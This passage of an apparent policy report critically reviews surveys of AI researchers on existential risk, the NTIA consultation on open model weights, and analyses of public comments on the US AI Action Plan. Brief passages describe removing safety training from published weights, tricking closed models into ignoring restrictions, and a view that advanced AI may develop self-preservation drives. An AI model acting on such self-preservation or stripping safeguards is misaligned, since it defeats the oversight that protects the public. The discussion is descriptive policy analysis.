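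Parry and colleagues describe the range of the middle half of the outbreak forecasts as "substantially narrower" in the second survey. Respondents also agreed closely about a repeat of the trial, with half expecting between 6% and 7.5% of the people with AI to succeed in 2026. The groups' median forecasts for the 2025 trial had ranged from 16% to 40%.

This is unusually direct evidence that new data can reduce disagreement among experts, and it supports gathering evidence before deciding on a rule when there is time. But the respondents received the trial result and the other forecasts together, and the forecasts could have produced some convergence on their own. A comparison group that saw only the forecasts would have separated the two effects. Twelve people also dropped out, and if they held extreme views, the range would have narrowed without anyone changing their mind.

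The new forecasts could be wrong even though they agree more closely. Only four people with AI succeeded, so an identical trial could easily produce one success or nine. Respondents expected the success rate to rise slowly, with median forecasts of 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. The earlier panel had also expected slow progress on the virology test.

Researchers removed protections from some models in the trial to measure what the AI could do, so the results don't show how many beginners those protections would have stopped. A trial could measure that by giving one group protected models and another group unprotected ones, but as long as so few people succeed with either, that trial would need to be far larger than this one to detect a difference.

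## Surveys of the wider AI research community

The studies so far relied mostly on specialists in AI safety, governance or biosecurity. Most AI researchers work on something else, such as translation or image recognition. The results of two large surveys of these researchers seem to conflict on how much researchers fear a catastrophe. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked them to name their biggest worry about AI, about 3% mentioned existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. When AI Impacts, a research group in California, asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

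### Who took part

The UCL team published its first results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) covers the researchers' worries in more detail. The team had collected AI papers from arXiv, where researchers share work before peer review, and emailed a random selection of the papers' authors. Grace and colleagues, who ran the AI Impacts survey, wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal.

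| | UCL | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Summer 2024 | October 2023 |
| People invited | 99,516 | About 20,000 |
| Started the survey | 7.6% | 15% |
| Finished it | 5.3% | 14% |
| Responses analysed | 4,260 | 2,778 |
| Payment | None | $50 |

The two teams give different response rates for the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, while AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Katja Grace defends her group's methods, gives 4%. The higher figure counts everyone who started the survey, and the lower one matches the 4,260 people whose answers the UCL team analysed. AI Impacts' own survey had a higher response rate than either figure, which leaves less room for people with strong opinions to dominate its results.

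UCL's sample covers a wider range of researchers, including scientists who use AI as a tool in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. AI Impacts' list of conferences left out those devoted to AI ethics, as Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

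### What the 3% means

The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each in up to three. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this share was about the same in industry and academia.

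The share of answers expressing each worry depends on how the team defined its categories. O'Donovan and colleagues combine four categories about how people use AI, and report that nearly a quarter of answers fell into at least one of them. They do not combine the categories about very advanced AI (existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and human disempowerment), which add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The true share is probably somewhat lower because one answer can count in two categories. But someone afraid that terrorists will use AI to start a pandemic might appear only under malicious use. Karanam acknowledges that sorting the answers took subjective judgement and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

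A larger problem is that people can have a worry without naming it. When the same respondents were given a list of possible harms, 77% ticked misinformation, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, but only 8.8% had named it in the open question. The 8.8% figure understates concern about misinformation, and the 3.4% for existential risk may understate concern in the same way.

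### Why the two questions give different pictures

The 3% is a share of people, whereas AI Impacts' 5% is a probability, so both can be right. A researcher might think AI has a 10% chance of eventually causing human extinction and also be nearly certain that it will spread false information before the next election. If asked for only one worry, that researcher could easily name false information.

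People answering an open question mostly give what comes to mind first, which tends to be something recent or close to their own work. With a probability question, everyone has to consider the named outcome, including people who would never have brought it up. The MIT Delphi study shows a similar effect within a single panel. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts for their top concerns, but twentieth when those who knew about each risk rated its severity.

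AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which covers more than extinction. It acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

The surveys' results are much more alike when the questions are similar. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%). Both groups of researchers worry a great deal about misinformation, and Grace and colleagues' results give no reason to think that extinction is their respondents' main concern.

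### Which question is more useful

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Others object to how AI Impacts set up its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take part because many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He noted that for some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

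Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to a question on AI's long-run effects but not to the questions that asked directly about extinction, and the medians for both kinds of question were similar. The results also show the variety of views. On the most general extinction question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, and the mean was 16%, far above the median of 5%.

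Better evidence that the numbers are imprecise is that answers change with how the question is presented. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could do every occupation. The two questions are nearly the same, but the forecasts put a 50% chance at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In a separate study, college graduates gave probabilities of existential catastrophe nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant a tiny probability would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain the 69-year gap between the task and occupation forecasts.

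Critics also suspect that people who fear AI were more likely to respond. AI Impacts has received money from funders associated with effective altruism, and Grace acknowledges that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part. But the invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people with strong fears about AI cannot be responsible for that figure.

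Grace defends surveying researchers mainly by arguing that every AI policy already depends on guesses about the future, so it is better to know what informed people guess. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents also gave extinction at least a 10% chance. Even if many of their estimates are far off, this disproves the claim that nobody in the field takes extinction seriously.

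UCL's open question can't show how many researchers dismiss the risk, but it is the better guide to what they think about unprompted. The UCL paper also recommends that policymakers work on risks of clear public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". That doesn't follow from the answers, because a danger that few people name as their greatest worry can still be likely or severe enough to justify a rule.

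### What they think about specific controls

UCL also asked the researchers what AI companies should be allowed to train models on. Only about a quarter thought companies should be free to use any publicly available text or images, while more than 65% wanted companies to either get permission or let creators opt out. Among academics, 47% supported the strictest option, explicit permission from the original creator, compared with 43% of researchers in industry. O’Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference between the sectors.

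In an earlier poll, only 37% of the British public chose explicit permission, but a quarter of respondents answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Among people with an opinion, about half of each group wanted explicit permission.

Industry researchers were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but they were almost as willing as academics to restrict their own sector's use of data. Most of them probably don't work for the few companies that train the largest models, so the restriction would place little burden on their employers.

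Two-thirds of UCL's respondents would hold the creators of AI systems responsible for the systems' effects. "Responsible" could mean anything from moral blame to unlimited legal liability, so this result is weak evidence of which law respondents would support.

Most of UCL's respondents also agreed that advanced AI models should be open source. They differ most clearly here from the specialists in GovAI's 2023 survey, most of whom wanted labs to keep powerful models closed unless opening them was demonstrably safe. Some of this difference comes from the wording, because UCL's statement had no safety condition and did not define "open source". But the two groups may well disagree, since academics often need open models for their research and safety specialists spend more time thinking about misuse.

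Answers about the speed of AI development depend heavily on the question. About 40% of UCL's respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Some of that 40% would probably be happy with the current speed rather than a slower one. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents which speed would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have shifted as the technology advanced, but the difference could also come from the sample or the question.

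Support for a precaution can also be much higher than support for a law. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers only AI that might have experiences of its own. Of about 260 AI researchers, 68% agreed that developers should put safeguards in place now, 41% that governments should pass regulation now, and 15% that governments should ban such systems.

### Does knowing more about AI safety go with more concern?

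Some specialists think other AI researchers are less worried because they don't know the arguments. Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI professionals and graduate students. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Most of the 1,090 people Field invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Most of the safety researchers who took part came from a fellowship programme that also funded the study.

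Field describes two clusters of opinion. In the "controllable tool" view, future AI will have no goals of its own, people can always switch it off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AI will develop drives such as self-preservation, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others.

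Some AI experts hold views from both clusters, so the clusters aren't separate camps of people. Field found that 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, which belong to opposite clusters. The two are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

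Many respondents were unfamiliar with concepts that safety researchers use routinely. The table shows the percentage who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Meaning | Little or no familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% |
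| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

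Familiarity with AI safety concepts was weakly associated with greater concern. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger on some questions. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people were familiar with it, so the 15% represents about four people.

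Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between familiarity and concern can't establish this, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers and may learn the vocabulary from colleagues who share their fears. The safety researchers in the sample knew the concepts and were very worried, and even a handful of such people can create a correlation among 111 respondents. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning than others did, which similarly doesn't show that learning more about it would reduce their concern.

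An experiment within the survey came closer to testing cause and effect. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or, for comparison, a news article that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, so the groups were small, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what months of study might do.

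AI Impacts' much larger survey also offers little evidence that ignorance explains the lack of concern. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities of extinction similar to or somewhat higher than those from respondents who had barely thought about them.

### Whom a government should ask

GovAI's specialists strongly support restrictions on open models, while most researchers in UCL's sample want openness, so the advice a government hears depends on which group it consults. Inviting a random sample of the field stops officials from choosing, even by accident, the people most likely to agree with them. This method suits questions on which ordinary researchers have direct experience, such as how they use open models or how a limit on training data would affect their work.

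A survey of the wider AI research community is less suitable for deciding how to test a model for deception. If more than half of researchers barely know what scalable oversight is, their average rating of an oversight method will be based largely on guesses. Specialists can judge the details better, but many chose their field because they were already worried about AI risk. Officials can use both groups' answers if they report them separately, since a combined average would mostly reflect how many people they invited from each group.

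Organisers of expert panels also need to invite the leading AI companies by name, not just "industry" in general. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, describes a divide between researchers at these companies, who regularly discuss AI that improves itself, and academics, who were sceptical. The study recommends that policy discussions include both. Its interviewees also doubted that red lines would work and preferred transparency, whereas respondents to the 2024 survey on thresholds supported red lines. Twenty-five interviews can't show how common either opinion is, but the difference suggests that a panel's support for red lines may depend on who is on it.

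Surveys should also begin with an open question, because a list of dangers suggests answers to respondents. Officials can then ask everyone about the particular harm a rule is meant to prevent, and about the rule itself. Neither UCL nor AI Impacts reports what researchers think of third-party audits or capability thresholds, so the near-unanimous support for audits in GovAI's survey is still only the opinion of specialists.

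## Public comments on releasing model weights openly

GovAI's specialists and UCL's respondents differed on whether powerful models should be open. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, asked the public the same question. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, had called for a public consultation on open-weight models. NTIA received 332 comments, according to its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

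### The restriction in dispute

A model's weights are its learned parameters. If a developer keeps them private, people can use the model only through a website or a programming interface, where the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and block users. Once the developer publishes the weights, it gives up that control, and anyone can alter the model.

The consultation asked whether the government should restrict publication of the most capable models' weights. The order covered models that have at least tens of billions of weights and could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A restriction could be a ban, a licence, an export control or a duty to release the model in stages, so two commenters who opposed "restrictions" may have opposed different things.

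### Arguments for holding back

Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, made a detailed case for caution on behalf of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argued that safety training mostly leaves a model's dangerous abilities intact and only makes the model less likely to use them. Anyone who has the weights can reverse that training cheaply, and can add new abilities with further training. The developer can't recall the weights if people later discover a dangerous ability. Withers thought models were not yet much use for sophisticated cyberattacks partly because public training data was scarce, and that a hostile government might have the missing data.

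His other main argument was that releasing weights openly helps China get around US limits on advanced chip sales, which are meant to slow its development of powerful AI. A Chinese lab that downloads an American model doesn't need the chips to train it. Withers pointed out that leading Chinese labs had already used the design and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models about as good. This example only partly supports his argument, because those labs trained their own weights. Withers acknowledged that ideas about design can matter for longer than any one set of weights, but releasing the weights necessarily reveals the design too.

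He suggested that the US could encourage the spread of models roughly equal to China's or slightly better, and discourage the release of its most advanced ones, as long as it stayed ahead. He did not ask for a general ban.

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wanted the government to decide in advance what should follow from a model's test results. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, The Future Society recommended thresholds, safeguards and risk categories, including one for "unacceptable" risk. It also worried that overly strict rules would leave the market to a few companies. OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, said there was room for both open and closed ones. It reported that keeping its own models closed had let it study and reduce risks discovered only after release.

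### Arguments for openness

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes its own models, argued that restrictions would have major drawbacks and comparatively little benefit. Open models let outsiders look for signs of danger in a model's inner workings and training, and let hospitals use AI without sending patients' data to another company. Databricks, which sells data and AI services, thought developers should be free to publish even the most capable models. It wanted legal duties to fall mainly on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes.

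The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, compared open models to encryption. In the 1990s the US restricted exports of strong encryption software, but people abroad could often get it anyway. The think tank expected limits on open models to be similarly ineffective and to make American companies less competitive. The comparison was imperfect in 2024, because a restriction is more likely to work when there are few suppliers. A few programmers can write encryption software, but Withers expected the cost of training a leading model to pass $1 billion within a few years.

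Meta argued that making American open models widely available served the national interest. Withers disagreed because rivals can use the same models, and gain more from them if their own are worse. But he accepted that rivals who relied on American models might neglect their own research. Competition with China was central to both submissions, which differed on whether depending on American technology would hold China back more than access to it would help.

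Some commenters also questioned their opponents' motives. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned NTIA about AI companies that exaggerate the risks of open models to protect themselves from competition. Meta and Databricks had commercial reasons to favour openness, so this objection could apply to either side.

### Marginal risk

Many submissions focused on marginal risk, the extra danger from publishing a model's weights compared with what people can already do. Researchers from Stanford and Princeton urged the government to base its policy on marginal risk relative to closed models. NTIA adopted this approach and reported that commenters generally agreed with it.

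A new model's marginal risk depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 2% chance of success with a search engine, 2.9% with the best open model already available and 3% with the new one. The new model's marginal risk is one percentage point compared with the search engine but a tenth of a point compared with the older model. If a closed model would also give the attacker a 3% chance, because people can trick it into ignoring its restrictions, publishing the new model's weights adds no risk compared with the closed model.

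NTIA used all three comparisons. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, greater than the risk from other technologies and, when the policy was a restriction on weights, greater than the risk from open models already in circulation. The last condition is sensible for a single decision, because a government can't withdraw the older models. Over a series of decisions, it can let a serious risk build up. Ten releases that each add a tenth of a point to an attacker's chance of success raise it by a full point, although no single release looks dangerous. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one, but its test doesn't prevent such a release. Officials could also compare each new model with a fixed starting point, such as what was available in 2024.

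People who accept the test and agree about the evidence can still disagree about what to do when the evidence is thin. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted decisions based on "sound science", not unsubstantiated concerns, which means a developer may publish the weights until somebody shows that the danger is real. The specialists in GovAI's survey mostly preferred the opposite default, that a developer keeps the weights private until it can show that publishing them is safe.

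In 2024, there was little evidence about the risks of releasing model weights. NTIA concluded that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It could say little about future models because researchers had mostly studied models that were already public. It warned that without better monitoring, proof that a model was too dangerous to release might come only after its release.

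### Who wrote in

In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) examined who responded and what NTIA did with the responses. She counted 326 comments after removing duplicates.

| Type of respondent | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks and research groups | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Trade associations | 9 | 3% |
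| Other | 4 | 1% |

Most respondents supported open models, though many also described risks. Aaronson thinks that most named respondents had a direct stake in the subject and that few ordinary consumers took part. Of the individual respondents, 81 (34%) were anonymous, so it is hard to know their expertise or interests.

The wider public may be much less keen on openness. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47% opposed it and 30% didn't know. The question summarised both sides' arguments, including the claim that bad actors could use such models to build biological weapons, so many respondents may have been reacting to an idea that was new to them. The contrast is still a good reason not to treat the docket as a measure of public opinion.

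NTIA asked 52 questions, counting sub-questions, and gave people about five weeks to reply. The comments are difficult to compare because most people answered only one or two questions, and a few sent tweets or artwork. Databricks was one of the few commenters to answer every question.

Aaronson's main complaint is that NTIA's final report "barely referred" to the comments. She found no account of what the public had said or how it had affected the recommendations. NTIA also cancelled a planned discussion with her about the process.

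The criticism is fair but slightly overstated. NTIA wrote that its findings rested "in large part" on the comments and on its meetings with interested groups, and it quotes several submissions by name in its endnotes. One note, on the idea that openness is a matter of degree, quotes eight submissions, seven of them from organisations. An official can reasonably give more space to a detailed technical argument than to a short message of support. But NTIA did not say which arguments it found persuasive or why it rejected the others, so commenters could not tell whether their submissions had made any difference.

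### NTIA's decision

In July 2024 NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would make evidence harder to collect, because outside researchers learn about AI by studying open models.

Instead, it wanted the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. Officials would choose measurable warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign and list possible responses in advance. If a model crossed a threshold and its marginal risks substantially outweighed its marginal benefits, the government could restrict access to that class of model or take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials.

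NTIA illustrated this with a grid for the risk that AI helps someone build a weapon. One side showed how much training a person would still need, and the other how easily they could buy the materials. Officials would consider restricting models if AI enabled a hobbyist to make the weapon, however tightly the law controlled the materials, but not if it enabled only people with a relevant doctorate. A study like Active Site's laboratory trial with beginners could help officials place a model on the grid.

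The grid was only an example, and NTIA left it to specialists in each field to set the real thresholds. It also acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

It also proposed tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Officials could test the best closed models to see what open models would soon be able to do, and use that time to decide on a response.

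### What became of the monitoring

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, six months after NTIA's report (Ropes & Gray, 2026). NTIA's recommendations had no legal force of their own, and the revocation removed the order supporting its monitoring plan before the government had built the system.

Some government testing that began under Biden has continued. Under voluntary agreements, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, tests major developers' models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing their most advanced models (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

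Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the framework exempted American companies' open-weight models and that the White House had no plans to publish it. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told companies they might extend the framework to open models later. NTIA, by contrast, had recommended setting criteria for which models to test before their weights became public, and publishing the results as far as possible.

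The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles, so identical checks would create paperwork without equal protection. But that difference is also a reason to test open models more carefully before release, because a company that later finds a problem can fix or withdraw a closed model but can't make an open model's weights private again.

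Testing closed models could still give the government the early warning that NTIA wanted, but the warning time is now short. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. NTIA's consultation and report alone took about nine months from Biden's order. Hedlin says the gap is narrowing, though Withers thought in 2024 that rising costs and secrecy might widen it.

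Most of the leading open models are also now Chinese, which weakens the case for restricting American ones. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that foreign models will remain available whatever the US requires of its own developers. If an attacker can download an equally capable Chinese model, an American release adds little risk. This argument doesn't apply to an American model clearly better than anything China has published, the kind Withers most wanted to hold back.

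The release of Kimi K3, a capable open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, started a new round of debate in the summer of 2026. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reported in August that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese models. By mid-October it had imposed no general ban and was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

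The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a congressional bill that would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were also negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models.

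Many of the arguments are the same as in 2024. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that had asked NTIA not to restrict open models, made much the same request to lawmakers in December 2026 (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Some commenters had also told NTIA that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include speech protections in case those commenters are right.

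## Public comments on the US AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to put in a new national plan for AI. It published 10,068 responses, about thirty times as many as NTIA had received on open-weight models a year earlier.

President Trump ordered the AI Action Plan in January. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the docket page of a federal office that helped run the consultation, the plan was meant to sustain America's dominance in AI and keep unnecessary requirements from hampering companies. The request for comments asked for "priority actions" to include in the plan. Anyone who wanted stricter rules therefore had to dispute that purpose or present the rules as a way to achieve it.

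### Who wrote in

Tech Brew (2025) reported that the governor of New York, the chief executive of OpenAI and Paul McCartney wrote or co-signed comments. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, counts 9,313 individuals, or 93% of respondents. About 40% of these individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. More than 90% of their comments were very short, negative and without policy detail, and about 95% concerned copyright, often its effects on artists.

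Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios said in the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the number of comments showed Americans' "deep interest" in AI's future. Most of the comments were about copyright. An illustrator may know a great deal about how image generators have affected illustrators' incomes, but a two-line comment about that contains no information on whether companies should test whether their models can help with weapons.

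A count of comments also depends on how a government asks for them. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied considerably with each government's outreach, the design of its consultation and local concerns. In Australia only 36% of respondents were individuals, a much smaller share than in the US, and a difference in public interest in AI presumably doesn't explain the whole gap.

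### Six outlooks

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, nevertheless call the docket a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". They read 45 submissions closely: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital investors, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology, and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify every comment in the docket by type of respondent and by primary and secondary outlook, chosen from a list of six.

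| Outlook | Main concern | Examples from the close readings |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, competitiveness and less regulation | OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Responsible AI advocate | Fairness, transparency and accountability | Microsoft, IBM, Workday |
| Open AI innovator | Open models and shared data | Meta, IBM, Cloudflare |
| Safety advocate | Long-term and catastrophic risks | Anthropic, Intel |
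| Public interest AI | Rights, consent and who benefits | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |
| National security hawk | AI as a strategic asset | Amazon, Microsoft, CrowdStrike |

The next table gives the size of each group and the outlooks that Carvão and colleagues found most typical of it, mainly from the close readings.

| Group | Comments | Typical outlooks |
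|---|---|---|
| Big Tech | 16 | Frontier labs and internet platforms mostly accelerationist, older business suppliers mostly responsible AI; few safety advocates |
| Small Tech | 249 | Mixed, with venture capital firms strongly accelerationist |
| Civil society | 9,318 | Public interest AI among academics and advocacy groups, responsible AI among companies outside technology |
| Discarded | 485 | None assigned |

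The model discarded comments it classified as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including a request for data centres in Utah and a comment calling AI a "huckster scam". The model gave no valid second outlook for a further 463 civil society comments. These mostly opposed the current direction of AI, and some called for development to stop. None of the six outlooks describes somebody who wants less AI, so the sorting shows little about how common that view was.

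### Who counts as civil society

The civil society group included individuals, non-profits, academics and governments, but also every trade association and every large company outside technology. It therefore included the US Chamber of Commerce and any comment from Boeing, although Lockheed Martin, which also makes military aircraft, was in Big Tech. Carvão and colleagues also manually moved a non-profit made up of technology companies from Big Tech to civil society. The same rule would put the Frontier Model Forum in civil society. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

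These organisations hardly affect the group's totals because individuals far outnumber them. If IFP's count is right, individuals wrote at least 8,828 of the 9,318 civil society comments (about 95%), even assuming that every discarded comment came from an individual. The civil society totals therefore mostly reflect the views of people worried about copyright.

Carvão and colleagues also conclude that civil society wants bias audits, legal redress and public oversight. The evidence comes largely from close readings of 11 submissions by universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. The conclusion may well be true of those organisations, but the thousands of individual comments are not further evidence for it.

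### What 85% agreement means

Before the full analysis, Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The labels matched about 99% of the time for respondent type and about 85% of the time for outlook.

The two models' 99% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 97% of the comments the researchers kept were in the civil society group. Two models that assigned groups at random in the same proportions would agree about 95% of the time.

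The 85% measures consistency, not accuracy. If each comment has a correct label, at least one model was wrong whenever they disagreed. When they agreed, both could be wrong for the same reason, since they were given the same instructions and were probably trained on much of the same text. The researchers also appear to have revised the instructions after this comparison, so the figure may not apply to the final labels. They corrected a few errors by hand, including one where the model had attributed a Microsoft engineer's personal comment to the company. But they don't report how often the labels matched those of people who read the same comments, which would have measured accuracy.

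The instructions also decided many of the labels in advance. The model had to prefer "public interest AI" over "responsible AI" when a comment focused on rights, consent or creative access. Nearly all the individuals wrote about copyright, so that one rule could determine thousands of labels. The model also had to classify a comment as a national security hawk's if it emphasised American leadership in international competition. The White House had asked how to sustain American dominance, so a company could receive this label for repeating the language of the question.

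Close reading also had problems. Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one advanced model could "collapse the export control regime", but Anthropic (2025) wrote "significantly harm" in its published submission. They also report that Amazon sees open models as a vulnerability, but the quotation they use to support this is about using AI for cyber defence and doesn't mention openness.

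Mistakes like these are easier to find when each label comes with the words that justify it. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) built a system that attached at least one exact quotation to every topic it identified, and applied it to 4,322 submissions to an EU consultation on online consumer protection. The system could also add topics that the researchers had not listed, such as age verification. The Harvard instructions called for a one-sentence reason or a quotation, so some labels may be supported only by the model's own explanation. Even when an exact quotation shows that somebody wrote the words, the label may not fit them. Carvão and colleagues did publish their data, so other researchers can check the labels against the comments.

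### Counting proposals instead of people

IFP set aside the comments from individuals and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions, nearly all from organisations. The resulting list is more useful to an official looking for ideas, but it is no better as a measure of opinion, because an organisation that makes thirty recommendations counts thirty times as much as one that makes only one.

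Of the recommendations, 1,129 concerned infrastructure, such as power stations and data centres. Another 605 concerned collecting evidence about AI's risks, including through standard tests for advanced models, third-party audits and incident reporting. IFP grouped proposals to *require* companies to report incidents with proposals to *allow* it, so the total doesn't show how many organisations wanted mandatory rules. IFP found that the developers of the most advanced models tended to avoid discussing risk evidence and to concentrate on infrastructure, deregulation and international engagement.

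Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan analysed 755 organisations' comments for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and compared them with the finished plan. They found that some organisations mainly wanted faster innovation, while others wanted more federal safeguards. Many commenters, including some who favoured lighter regulation, saw a need for some safeguards on high-risk uses. Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan use words such as "many" and "numerous" instead of counts, so their findings are harder to check than IFP's but depend less on how a model divided up the text.

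All three analyses cover the same docket. Copyright dominates when comments are counted by person, but when they are counted by recommendation, infrastructure is the largest of the topics that IFP describes in detail.

### Mandatory testing of frontier models

The submissions are most useful for finding out exactly what an organisation wants. The companies' own words show their differences on mandatory testing more clearly than the six outlooks do.

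Anthropic wrote that if there is evidence that AI poses critical risks to national security, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks." It first wanted the government to be able to produce and judge that evidence. Carvão and colleagues describe this as support for mandatory evaluations, which is fair as long as the condition is stated. Anthropic also reported that its newest model had made "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development, but it did not say whether that was enough evidence to justify a requirement.

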